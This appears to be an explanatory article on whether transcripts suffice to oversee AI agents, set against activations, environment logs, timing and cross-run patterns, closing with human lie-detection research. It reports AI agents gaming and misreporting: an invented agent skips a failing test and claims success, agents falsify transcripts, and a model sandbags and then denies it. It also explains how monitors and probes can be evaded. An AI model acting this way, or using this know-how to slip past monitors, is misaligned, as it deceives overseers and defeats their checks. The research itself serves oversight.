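# Whether transcripts are enough to oversee AI systems, or other records reveal what the text hides

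## Transcripts and the other records of what a model did

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. It works through a task in many steps with little human attention. Its overseers need to know whether it made a mistake, did something nobody authorised, or reached its goal in a way its users would have refused. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it works as intended.

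Most of that evidence reaches an overseer as a transcript, the text record of a run. A transcript contains the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls (requests to run a command or use another program) and their results, and the model's chain of thought if the developer keeps it. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The transcript is one channel, or kind of record, that an overseer can examine. There are several others, and it is an open question which of them reveal anything that a careful reading of the text would miss.

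An invented example shows how the channels differ. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a date function in a billing program and to keep going until all 42 tests pass. The agent rewrites the function, but the leap-year test still fails. The agent then edits a settings file to skip that test, reruns the tests, and reports success.

| Record | What it would hold for this run |
|---|---|
| Final answer | "Fixed the date bug. All tests pass." |
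| Tool calls and results | The edit to the settings file, and the test program's output: "41 passed, 1 skipped" |
| Chain of thought | Perhaps "leap-year test still failing, skip it for now"; perhaps only "run the tests again" |
| Activations | Thousands of numbers for every word-piece, including those of "All tests pass" |
| Environment log | Every command the machine executed and every file that changed |
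| Many runs | 200 attempts at similar tasks, in 30 of which the agent switched off a failing test |
| Timing | 50 seconds for the first test run and 8 for the last, because the leap-year test was the slow one |

Real models behave similarly. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations had attempted it. UK AISI uses "cheating" to mean actions outside the scope of the task. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their chains of thought often contained nothing about it.

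### Three scopes of transcript

Two people who say they read the transcript may have read quite different things. In the invented run, someone who reads only the final answer sees one false sentence and has nothing to check it against. The tool calls and results show that the sentence is false, because "1 skipped" appears a few lines above "all tests pass". The full transcript adds the chain of thought, which may show whether the agent skipped the test on purpose or forgot a setting it had changed while looking for the bug.

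How much of a transcript a monitor reads can make a large difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on open-weight reasoning models (models whose internals anyone can download), examined cases where a misleading hint influenced a model's answer. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and more than 90% for two of the models. In 0.5% of cases, the hint appeared in the answer but not in the reasoning. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, however, neither text mentioned the hint.

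For agents, the more important comparison is between monitors that see only actions and outputs and monitors that can also read the chain of thought. OpenAI built a suite of tests for this, and its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that the first kind performed far worse. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors with and without the reasoning on agents that had a hidden side task. The reasoning helped when the agent spelled out the side task there and its tool calls gave no sign of it. The paper still used only actions in its main experiments, because chains of thought may be missing or may misstate what drove the model.

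Researchers use the label "action-only" for different amounts of text. In work on agents, it usually covers tool calls. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which tests models that pass their input repeatedly through the same layers, the "action" in several tasks is just the final answer to a question. Monitors given only the action did much worse than monitors given the reasoning. The sample answers suggest this happened because, with more loops, some answers got shorter and dropped the sentence that tied them to a cue in the prompt, while the reasoning still contained it. A low score for action-only monitoring in a question-answering test therefore does not directly apply to an agent whose every command is recorded.

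A transcript also has more than one author. People write the instructions, the model writes the messages, tool calls and reasoning, and the scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools, adds the results and saves the file. A person can read all of it unaided, although a long run may fill hundreds of pages. The reasoning is readable only if the developer exposes it. For its comparison with other companies' models, OpenAI used ones that expose their full chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking.

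### Records outside the transcript

AI agents leave far more records of their work than human employees do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts this as an advantage of handing research work to AI, because logs, chains of thought and activations make an agent's work easier to audit than a human's. It also says that agents can be monitored continuously, which people would not accept.

Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally at each token (word-piece) it reads or writes. They are a by-product of computing the next token and vanish unless the model's operator saves them, so a customer who rents a model over the internet normally never gets them. People can't read activations unaided, so researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property, such as lying, from the numbers. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through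 Information Theory* (2026) formalizes the difference between monitoring text and monitoring activations. A chain-of-thought monitor observes the prompt *X* and the written reasoning *Z*<sub>T</sub>. An activation monitor also observes the internal computation *Z*<sub>L</sub>, so any advantage it has must come from information in *Z*<sub>L</sub> that the text lacks. Many working probes get less than this definition assumes, because they read activations from a single layer and see no text.

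An environment log is a record of what was actually done, written by the operating system, the code repository or the network gateway rather than by the model. It is mostly plain text that an engineer can read, but it is long and full of irrelevant entries. In the invented run it largely repeats the tool calls, but it becomes useful when the transcript is false. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which AI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face, and found that the agents had worked out how to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications. The agents falsified them because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had solved their exercises. A log helps against this kind of tampering only if the agent can't also edit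 the log.

Some evidence is a rate or pattern across many runs, which an overseer will miss by reading transcripts one at a time, however carefully. This can be true even when every transcript is readable. One skipped test may be a slip, but 30 in 200 runs, all of them tests the agent had failed, look like a habit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists this among the practical difficulties: signals may drift over time, emerge only in aggregate, or be scattered across the parts of a system.

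Timing records come from the clocks of the machines that host the model and its tools. They show how long the model took to produce a token or a message, how long a command ran, and when each step happened. Anyone can read a duration, but it means little without a baseline. Only a developer who knows the test suite would notice the drop from 50 seconds to 8, and a faster server would produce the same drop.

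### Monitors and their scores

A monitor is a person, language model or classifier that reads a channel and flags suspect behaviour. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers use them mainly for cases that something else has already flagged. One frontier AI agent now commonly reviews the actions and reasoning of another, alongside conventional security and network monitoring, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) says that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors in training, evaluation and deployment. Classifiers are narrower and cheaper to run. A probe is one kind, and the simplest are fixed rules, such as an alert whenever an agent edits a test file.

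Most monitors give each run a suspicion score, and the overseer picks a threshold: a run that reaches or exceeds it counts as flagged. Suppose a monitor scores seven runs, two bad and five harmless:

- bad runs: 9 and 5
- harmless runs: 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1

With the threshold at 5, the monitor flags both bad runs and one harmless run. Its recall, the share of bad cases that it flags, is 2 out of 2, or 100%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 1 out of 5, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false alarm but makes the monitor miss one of the bad runs, so the false positive rate falls to zero and recall falls to 50%. Both numbers are needed to judge a monitor, since one that flags everything has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate.

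AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The seven runs, two bad and five harmless, form ten pairs of one bad and one harmless run. The bad run with a score of 9 scored higher than all five harmless runs, and the one with a score of 5 scored higher than four, so the AUROC is 9/10, or 0.9.

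Even a monitor with a result that looks this strong can be unusable, because harmless runs vastly outnumber bad ones in real deployments. At a false positive rate of 20%, a company with 10,000 harmless runs a day would have 2,000 false alarms to review. Some researchers therefore also report a partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve where the false positive rate stays below a set limit. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* sets that limit at 20% for one of its datasets. The paper also tests selected monitors three times each on the same runs to measure how much the results vary, because a language model with some randomness in its output can give the same transcript different scores.

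### The UK AI Security Institute's map of oversight

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) is the broadest recent survey of these channels. It draws on a literature review, original analysis, and 25 interviews with experts from frontier AI developers, government, NGOs and academia. The Institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, divides the field into four surfaces: internal activations, chain of thought, external actions, and communication between agents. The report's abstract has a slightly different list of five sources of signal: model behaviour, reasoning, internals, memory architectures (how a system stores what it has learned), and honesty training (teaching a model to be forthcoming, for instance by confessing).

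Neither list has a separate entry for environment logs or timing, but the report recommends that developers keep enough logs to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. In a personal note alongside the executive summary, Taylor names logging, incident response and the search for diffuse patterns as neglected areas of oversight.

On the relative worth of the channels the report takes clear positions:

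- Chain of thought is the most informative signal at present. It helps overseers detect reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and evaluation gaming (behaving differently on recognising a test), and it is among the most persuasive kinds of evidence for decision-makers.
- Action-only monitoring is a floor. It gives a baseline of oversight on tasks where a harmful action is plainly incriminating, and it is not sufficient on its own.
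- White-box methods, which examine a model's internals, are a promising backstop but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes have started to appear in some production systems, while the more advanced techniques remain experimental.

This ranking rests more on informed opinion and published work than on direct comparisons between channels, and the first judgement may become outdated. The report counts more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade. In September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, a change OpenAI called unintentional. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

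Taylor thinks overseers can usually catch today's AI systems when they deliberately do something bad, either through the chain of thought or because the system admits it. Flaws that the model is unaware of, such as an isolated backdoor (a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour), are much harder to catch. Reading the model's reasoning more closely helps least in these cases, because a model cannot write down what it has no access to.

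The experts disagreed over whether watching actions will be enough to prevent harm. The proposal goes beyond having a person read tool calls and includes control protocols, which are safeguards that block a suspicious action, undo it, or have the model produce another attempt. In the invented run, a rule against editing test settings would have stopped the agent whatever its reasoning contained. Such a rule also keeps working if models stop reasoning in readable text. But some harmful actions look innocent. An agent that writes a subtly weak password check leaves a tool call much like any other, and a monitor without access to the reasoning may not flag it. The dispute is therefore largely about what share of harmful actions the monitor can recognize as the agent takes them, and that share is likely to shrink as agents take on work that their overseers find hard to follow. If safeguards on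 actions suffice, a company can deploy a model whose motives it does not fully trust. Otherwise, it needs stronger evidence beforehand that the model is aligned.

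## When another channel can tell an overseer more than the text

An extra channel is worth reading if it changes what an overseer can conclude after reading the transcript. In the invented run, the drop in running time from 50 seconds to 8 suggests that the agent skipped the slow leap-year test, but an overseer who has already seen "41 passed, 1 skipped" learns nothing from it. If the test program had printed no summary, the timing record would be valuable.

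Information theory makes this idea exact. Let Y be the fact the overseer wants to know, T the transcript, and Z the record from another channel. Z adds information about Y if

I(Y; Z | T) > 0

This quantity is the conditional mutual information of Y and Z given T, or H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, Z), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It measures how much reading Z after the transcript reduces the remaining uncertainty about Y, averaged over many runs. It is zero when the transcript already contains everything Z could reveal about Y, even if Z alone would be a strong clue.

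The same quantity, I, limits how much a second record can improve an overseer's accuracy. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) proved in *Pando* that for a yes-or-no fact, the record can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(½I), with I in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.02 nats, no overseer can gain more than ten percentage points, and a real one may gain nothing.

### Activations and the argument from determinism

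By this definition, activations look useless. A model computes them from its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the tokens it has read and written, so anyone with the weights and every token could recompute them exactly. They contain nothing that the weights and text do not. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showing that the language model BERT's internal representations of a sentence hold no more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. The proof relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can lose information about something but never add it.

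The argument requires the complete text, so it fails if the developer has removed the chain of thought. It also doesn't apply to environment logs or timing, which come from machines outside the model. But even for activations and a complete transcript, the argument has two exceptions.

One reason another channel can add information is that an overseer who reads only the text doesn't know the model's weights. Two models can write the same words for different reasons, and the activations are evidence about which model wrote them. When the overseer is uncertain about the weights, I(Y; Z | T), the information Z gives about Y beyond the text T, can be above zero.

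Activations also contain the results of computation that a reader can't do unaided. An auditor with a copy of the weights has, in principle, everything needed to work out whether training left a hidden goal in the model, but can't find the answer by looking through billions of numbers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare this kind of situation to intercepting an enemy's encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages, so in standard information theory the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text. But it is nearly useless to any real reader until someone decrypts it.

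Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of readers with limited abilities. Usable information is how much Z reduces the lowest average prediction error that any reader in V can reach. If V includes every possible reader, this becomes ordinary mutual information. With a limited V, computation can create usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

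Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Conditional probing*. They train one classifier on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activations, then subtract the first score from the second. The second classifier needs both inputs because activations that encoded only the exceptions to a rule would look useless if compared with the baseline on their own, even though they supply what it lacks. For an overseer, the baseline is the transcript, and V is the set of competent readers the overseer can use. The added signal, measured this way, shrinks whenever text monitors improve.

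### Two models, one denial

Suppose an auditor asks two models whether they have a hidden goal of steering customers to a particular cloud provider. Training gave only the first model this goal, but both answer, "No, I have no such goal." Because the transcripts are identical, an auditor with no other evidence about which model has the goal will be right half the time. This leaves one bit of uncertainty. A probe that flagged 90% of the lying denials and 10% of the honest ones would remove about 0.53 bits of it and raise accuracy to 90%.

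Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a real version of this case, in which a probe separated the two kinds of denial almost perfectly. Because what counts as deception is philosophically uncertain and usually depends on intent, they trained their probes to detect knowing falsehoods instead. A response contains a knowing falsehood if the model believes at least one of its statements to be false, given everything that came before. Such a statement can happen to be true, since the definition depends on what the model believes. They say that a model believes something if it meets any of three tests:

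- **Contextual evidence.** The earlier text contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The prompt contains some pressure to deny it, and the model affirms it once researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible. For example, a model may choose the same exam answer every time until someone adds a hint pointing to a different one.
- **Training-instilled belief.** The model does well on training data that it could only have mastered by internalizing the fact.

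A knowing falsehood is contextual if the first test establishes the belief, because the transcript alone is then enough to identify the falsehood. Otherwise it is introspective. Hollinsworth and colleagues call falsehoods about well-known facts pseudo-contextual, because the belief comes from training but a reader can safely assume that any competent model has it.

In the invented run, "All tests pass" is a contextual falsehood because the test output contradicts it. The false denial of a hidden goal is an introspective falsehood. The definition counts the chain of thought as context, so the classification depends on how much of the text survives. If the model had first written "I must not reveal the goal", its denial would be contextual, but a reader who couldn't see that reasoning would still have to guess whether the denial was true.

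Sincere errors are harder to classify. Suppose the agent switched off the leap-year test while looking for the bug and then forgot about it. It believes its report, so a perfect detector of belief would not flag it. The contextual-evidence test would still classify the report as a knowing falsehood, because "1 skipped" was in the text. That classification is right only if the model took in what it read, which is less certain when the transcript runs to hundreds of pages. An overseer who wants to know whether the tests passed can check the tool results, whatever the agent believed.

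The definition does not cover statements that are true but misleading. "41 tests passed and none failed" is accurate, but it leaves the user thinking that the program is fine. Even a perfect probe for falsehoods would miss this. The tool results would again reveal the omission, or the environment log would if the transcript were incomplete.

Training may also give a model a behaviour that it doesn't know about. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model that researchers had trained to underperform at mathematics and to deny doing so. Probes barely detected its denials until an example of the behaviour appeared in the context, and the paper gives evidence that before then the model may not have believed it had the goal of underperforming. A model can plausibly learn to do something without learning that it does it. If so, the denial was a sincere error and there was no lie to detect. Comparing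 the model's scores across many mathematics tests would be a better way to find the behaviour.

### Four conditions for an extra channel to help

The case for reading another channel depends on four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The text leaves the fact open.
2. The channel carries the fact.
3. Someone can read the fact from the channel with few enough false alarms.
4. The channel stays informative when developers train the model to look good, or when the model has a motive to.

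*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) defines a monitor's input as settling a claim if the claim is true of every computation that could have produced that input. A monitor that reads the transcript plus something else can therefore beat a transcript reader only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. A monitor that reads only activations may do worse than a transcript reader, because a single activation may not preserve every detail of the text. This assumes a reader who draws every conclusion the text allows. Real readers miss some, so activations can also help with claims that the text settles but the reader fails to work out.

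The best objection, and one with good evidence behind it, is that the text usually settles the matter, so overseers would do better to use a stronger reader. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a 2025 paper on tools that describe activations in sentences, found that a language model given only the input text matched or beat those tools on existing tests. Denamganaï's review of work on lie detectors, agent monitors and audits also found that access to a model's internals helped less than hoped when the transcript already settled the answer. But even a stronger reader can't tell an honest denial from a lie when the two are worded identically. The objection is therefore strong for questions about what an agent did, but weak for questions about what the model believes or would do elsewhere.

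Researchers also struggle to show that a channel reveals what the text hides. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without such examples, a detector may score well by recognising something that merely accompanies deception, such as a topic or a role. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training on contextual falsehoods, which they can label from the text. For introspective falsehoods they still have to infer what the model believes, and that inference can go wrong, as the model trained to underperform at mathematics shows.

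Even when a transcript contains the necessary information, a monitor may fail to extract it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* distinguishes two such failures. An information gap means the monitor misunderstands how the reasoning leads to the output. An elicitation error means the monitor would misjudge the output even if it understood the reasoning. According to the paper, elicitation errors are likely to dominate with current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning.

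False alarms are the strongest practical objection to using probes. Suppose a probe catches 94% of bad runs and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, about what Hollinsworth and colleagues report for their matched denials. If 10 of 10,000 runs are bad, it will flag about 9 of them along with 300 harmless ones. A reviewer could check all 309 transcripts for contextual falsehoods, but nothing in the text would confirm or rule out an introspective one. That would take other evidence, such as further tests of the model.

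The last condition is difficult because the information in a channel depends on how developers trained the model. In an experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a mathematics environment accepted any negative number as a correct answer, and training also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still exploiting this flaw in its answers. An extra reward for reasoning that was informative about the output reduced the problem.

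Activations may look trustworthy only because developers have rarely trained models against probes. If developers rewarded low probe scores, models might learn to produce those too. Keeping a channel out of training removes that direct pressure, but a capable model could still learn to hide things for its own reasons. An environment log that the agent can't edit is more reliable because it records the agent's commands regardless of how the model thinks, though the agent can still choose commands that look harmless.

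### What a fair comparison needs

Published comparisons of monitors that read activations with monitors that read text have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers often give the two monitors different information or different training. A fair comparison gives both the same information up to the same moment. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studied agents that read tool results containing an attacker's planted instructions. Once an agent's harmful tool call is visible, a simple rule about unsafe tools catches it, so the comparison is most useful before the call. One classifier used sentences generated from the activations to separate agents that obeyed the instructions from those that didn't. Its AUROC was 0.934 when it could use every step, but 0.556 when it could use only the steps before the action, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sinha also found that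 proposed tool calls had leaked into the prompts in early tests and inflated the results.

The comparison should also include a text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe. Otherwise, it is between a probe trained on labelled cases and a language model that has only received instructions. Sinha trained both a probe and a text classifier to predict which attacked agents would obey. The probe scored 0.853, and the classifier, a simple one based on words and word pairs, scored 0.855. The agent's own model, asked to forecast its behaviour without training, did not recover the signal. If Sinha had compared the probe only with that forecast, activations would have appeared to add a great deal.

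Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg compared published probes, which read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's activations, with a classifier that used fragments of the conversation's text. The probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, and the classifier had accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98. The users in these conversations were role-played to reveal those attributes, so the comparison can't show whether the activations add information beyond the text.

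Matched pairs should differ only in the fact of interest. Sinha first trained probes to distinguish harmful runs from all others, including runs with no attack. On the main model tested, the resulting probe detected attacks with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored only 0.672 at predicting, before the action, which attacked agents would obey. Training the same type of probe only on attacked runs raised the prediction score to 0.763. Denamganaï proposes an even closer match, in which researchers alter a model's activations but leave the transcript unchanged, so a text reader could do no better than chance. The researchers would still have to check independently that the change produced the intended state and that the altered activations resemble natural ones.

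Testing on new situations helps separate a general signal from familiar wording. Garg examined probes that classify statements as true or false. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, a text classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score there is little evidence of a signal beyond the wording. When trained on these comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier fell to 0.49, which is chance. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer, closing 94% of the gap between floor and ceiling. This is much better evidence that the activations hold something that surface wording doesn't, although a reader who knows Spanish could judge the translations too.

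Finally, the gain must not come just from better questioning. A tool that inspects a model's internals may appear to reveal something that the model would have explained if asked, a problem Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. To control for it, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case had ten fields, such as the oversight level and the estimated risk, and each rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant fields.

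A pair of language models then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one additional source of evidence, and predicted its decisions on new cases. Their average accuracy was as follows:

| Evidence | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
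| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each field contributed to the answer, while circuit tracing tries to map the internal steps that produced it. In the column for true explanations, relevance patching beat the ten decisions alone by 6.4 points, but asking the models to explain themselves worked at least as well, so that gain alone doesn't show an advantage for interpretability. When the explanation was missing or false, relevance patching added about four or five points that questioning could not supply.

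Most of the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that those tools mostly detected which field was present and its value, rather than whether the field affected the decision. The models tested had two billion parameters and simple planted rules, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gains would be in a frontier model. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent try to improve on the existing tools, but after about 25 hours and 78 experiments it had gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

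## How well people detect lies from faces, voices and words

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much seeing or hearing a speaker helps people detect lies, compared with reading the words alone. In a typical experiment, volunteers tell the truth or lie about an opinion or an event while a camera records them. Other people, the judges, then decide which statements were lies. Researchers can give some judges the full recording and others only the sound, the silent picture or a transcript, and then compare their accuracy. The researchers know which statements are false because they told the speakers when to lie, whereas researchers who test lie detectors on AI models rarely have labels that certain.

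People are usually only slightly better than chance at telling whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 judges assessed strangers in real time, without training or aids such as polygraphs. The judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they leaned towards believing people, a tendency called truth bias. As a lie monitor, the average judge would have a recall of 47% and a false positive rate of 39%. The pooled results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.57.

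Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60% accuracy, and the best reached 73%. Bond and DePaulo attribute the high scores to chance, because results varied widely among studies with few judgements and converged as the number grew. The study with the most judgements, 10,304, found an accuracy of 54.3%.

### What sight and sound add to the words

Fifty of the studies gave judges the same kinds of statement in different media, which allowed 177 comparisons between media. Bond and DePaulo expressed each comparison as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. Across all the studies, judges who watched silent video averaged 50.5% and judges who also heard the sound averaged 54%. If the standard deviation were 8 points, a number invented for this example, *d* would be −3.5/8, or −0.44.

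| Comparison | Number of comparisons | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video against transcript | 10 | −0.28 |
| Silent video against audio | 34 | −0.37 |
| Silent video against video with sound | 58 | −0.44 |
| Audio against video with sound | 47 | −0.06 (not significant) |

Judges who watched silent video detected lies little better than chance, and less accurately than judges who had the words in any form. Accuracy did not differ significantly among judges who had transcripts, audio or video with sound.

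The evidence that seeing a speaker's face adds little to lie detection is firmer than the equivalent evidence for hearing the voice. In comparisons of audio with video that had sound, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of the picture was about 0.11 standard deviations. Far fewer studies used transcripts. At most 28 of the 177 comparisons could have been between a transcript and a recording with sound, so a small benefit from hearing the voice could have gone unnoticed.

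Judges may do so badly with silent video because they rely on a stereotype of liars as tormented and fidgety, and speakers can look that way for other reasons. When speakers had a strong motive to be believed, the share of judges watching silent video who thought them truthful fell from 54% to 47%. Motivation made no difference to how truthful speakers sounded. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed in 1969 that liars control their faces but give themselves away through their bodies. In the pooled studies, judges failed to tell lies from truths whether they saw only the face or only the body, although only nine groups saw the body alone.

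Two later experiments tested the effect of format directly. *Video killed the radio star?* (Evanoff, Porter and Black, 2014) used 20 televised appeals for help in finding a missing relative. Half of the speakers had killed that relative. The 231 students each judged all 20 appeals in one of four formats. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) gave 246 people eight statements each about bad experiences, such as an accident or a crime. Half of the statements were invented. The table gives the percentage of statements that judges classified correctly.

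| Format | Honest appeals | Killers' appeals | True experiences | Invented experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 63.4% | 44.8% | 58.8% | 39.5% |
| Audio | 52.8% | 52.9% | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| Video with sound | 51.6% | 51.0% | 58.2% | 36.6% |
| Silent video | 52.9% | 50.8% | not tested | not tested |

In the study of appeals, overall accuracy was 52.5% and did not differ significantly between formats. Students who read transcripts believed more of the speakers, so they judged more of the honest appeals correctly and fewer of the killers'. The clips averaged only about 17 seconds. Evanoff and colleagues calculated that their experiment had a statistical power of 0.25, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

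Evanoff and colleagues also suggest that observers may sense deception without consciously recognising it, but the emotions students reported after each clip offer little support for this. Those who watched video with sound reported almost identical sympathy for honest speakers (3.66 on a seven-point scale) and killers (3.69). Only transcript readers, who could neither see nor hear the speakers, felt more sympathy, sadness and fear for the honest ones.

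Bogaard and colleagues predicted that judges would do worst with video and sound, because appearances would distract them from the words. The difference they found was far too small to support this. But their judges' average accuracy was between 47% and 50% in every format, which is no better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about which format contains more information.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Several found that people judged audio more accurately than video with sound. A 2006 study of criminal suspects by Davis, Markus and Walters, cited by Evanoff and colleagues, found that accuracy was highest with audio and lowest with transcripts. These results suggest that if anything helps beyond the words, it is the voice rather than the face, but experiments do not find this effect reliably.

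### Wrong cues or weak cues

People may detect lies so badly because they look for the wrong signs, in which case teaching them the right ones should help. A rival explanation is that lying hardly changes how people behave, so even an observer who knew all the right signs would have little evidence to use.

People's beliefs about lying support the first explanation. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, people named avoiding eye contact as a sign of lying more often than any other sign, but the correlation between eye contact and lying is close to zero.

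*Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible cues. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth tellers, told less convincing stories and seemed more tense. Many behaviours showed little or no link with lying. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the cues from that review that researchers had studied at least ten times. Lies contained fewer details than truths (*d* = −0.30), and liars spoke at a slightly higher pitch (*d* = 0.21). Eye contact, smiling, hand movements and response time barely differed between liars and truth tellers (*d* between 0.00 and 0.02).

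A *d* of 0.30 is a small difference. If the amount of detail in lies and truths follows two bell curves of equal width, a random lie will contain less detail than a random truth about 58% of the time. For pitch, the corresponding figure is about 56%. Pitch is a cue that a recording adds to what is in a transcript, but it is too weak to help a judge much.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, set out to test the two explanations against each other. They first asked which cues people really use, whatever they say they use. For 66 cues, they calculated the correlation between the cue and judges' belief that the speaker was lying. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. They then compared these figures with cue validities from the studies that DePaulo and colleagues had collected:

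| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Looks away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Gives details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Tells a plausible story | −0.47 | −0.11 |

People relied much less on eye contact than they say they do. They paid more attention to whether a story was plausible and detailed, and whether the speaker seemed sure of it. The cues that judges associated with lying also tended to be more valid signs of it, with a correlation of 0.59 across the 57 cues that had figures for both. In 25 sets of speakers for whom researchers had measured both in the same study, the correlation was 0.72. Judges' main mistake was to treat weak cues as strong. The average cue had a correlation of about 0.25 with their judgements and only 0.09 with lying.

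These comparisons take one cue at a time, whereas real judges form an impression from many. Hartwig and Bond therefore used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people infer something they cannot see from uncertain signs. The model separates accuracy into three parts:

1. **How well cues predict lying.** Researchers record several cues for each speaker and fit an equation that predicts who is lying. The correlation between the predictions and the truth is *R*<sub>Dec</sub>. Pooling 59 sets of speakers gave 0.36.
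2. **How well cues predict judgements.** A second equation predicts from the cues which speakers the judges will think are lying. Its correlation with their actual judgements is *R*<sub>Per</sub>. Pooling 30 sets of speakers gave 0.63.
3. **How well the two match.** *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the first equation and those of the second. It is high if judges weigh the cues in roughly the way that would best reveal lies.

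If the errors of the two equations are unrelated, the correlation between judgements and the truth is the product of the three. Earlier research had put that correlation at 0.21, and few studies reported enough to measure *G*, so Hartwig and Bond solved for it:

*G* = 0.21 / (0.36 × 0.63) = 0.93

Weak cues explain poor lie detection much better than judges' reliance on the wrong cues does. The cues predict lying with a correlation of only 0.36. In research on other kinds of judgement, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80, and people's accuracy averages 0.56. If judges of lying relied on exactly the right cues but were otherwise no better, their accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to about 0.23. If the cues revealed lying perfectly and judges stayed as they are, it would rise to about 0.59.

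The figure of 0.93 is uncertain because it combines averages from different sets of studies. If the errors of the two equations are slightly related, as they are in other research on judgement, *G* falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. The main conclusion still holds, because a judge who weighed the recorded cues perfectly and consistently would reach only 0.36. That limit applies only to the cues researchers recorded, and they could have overlooked better ones.

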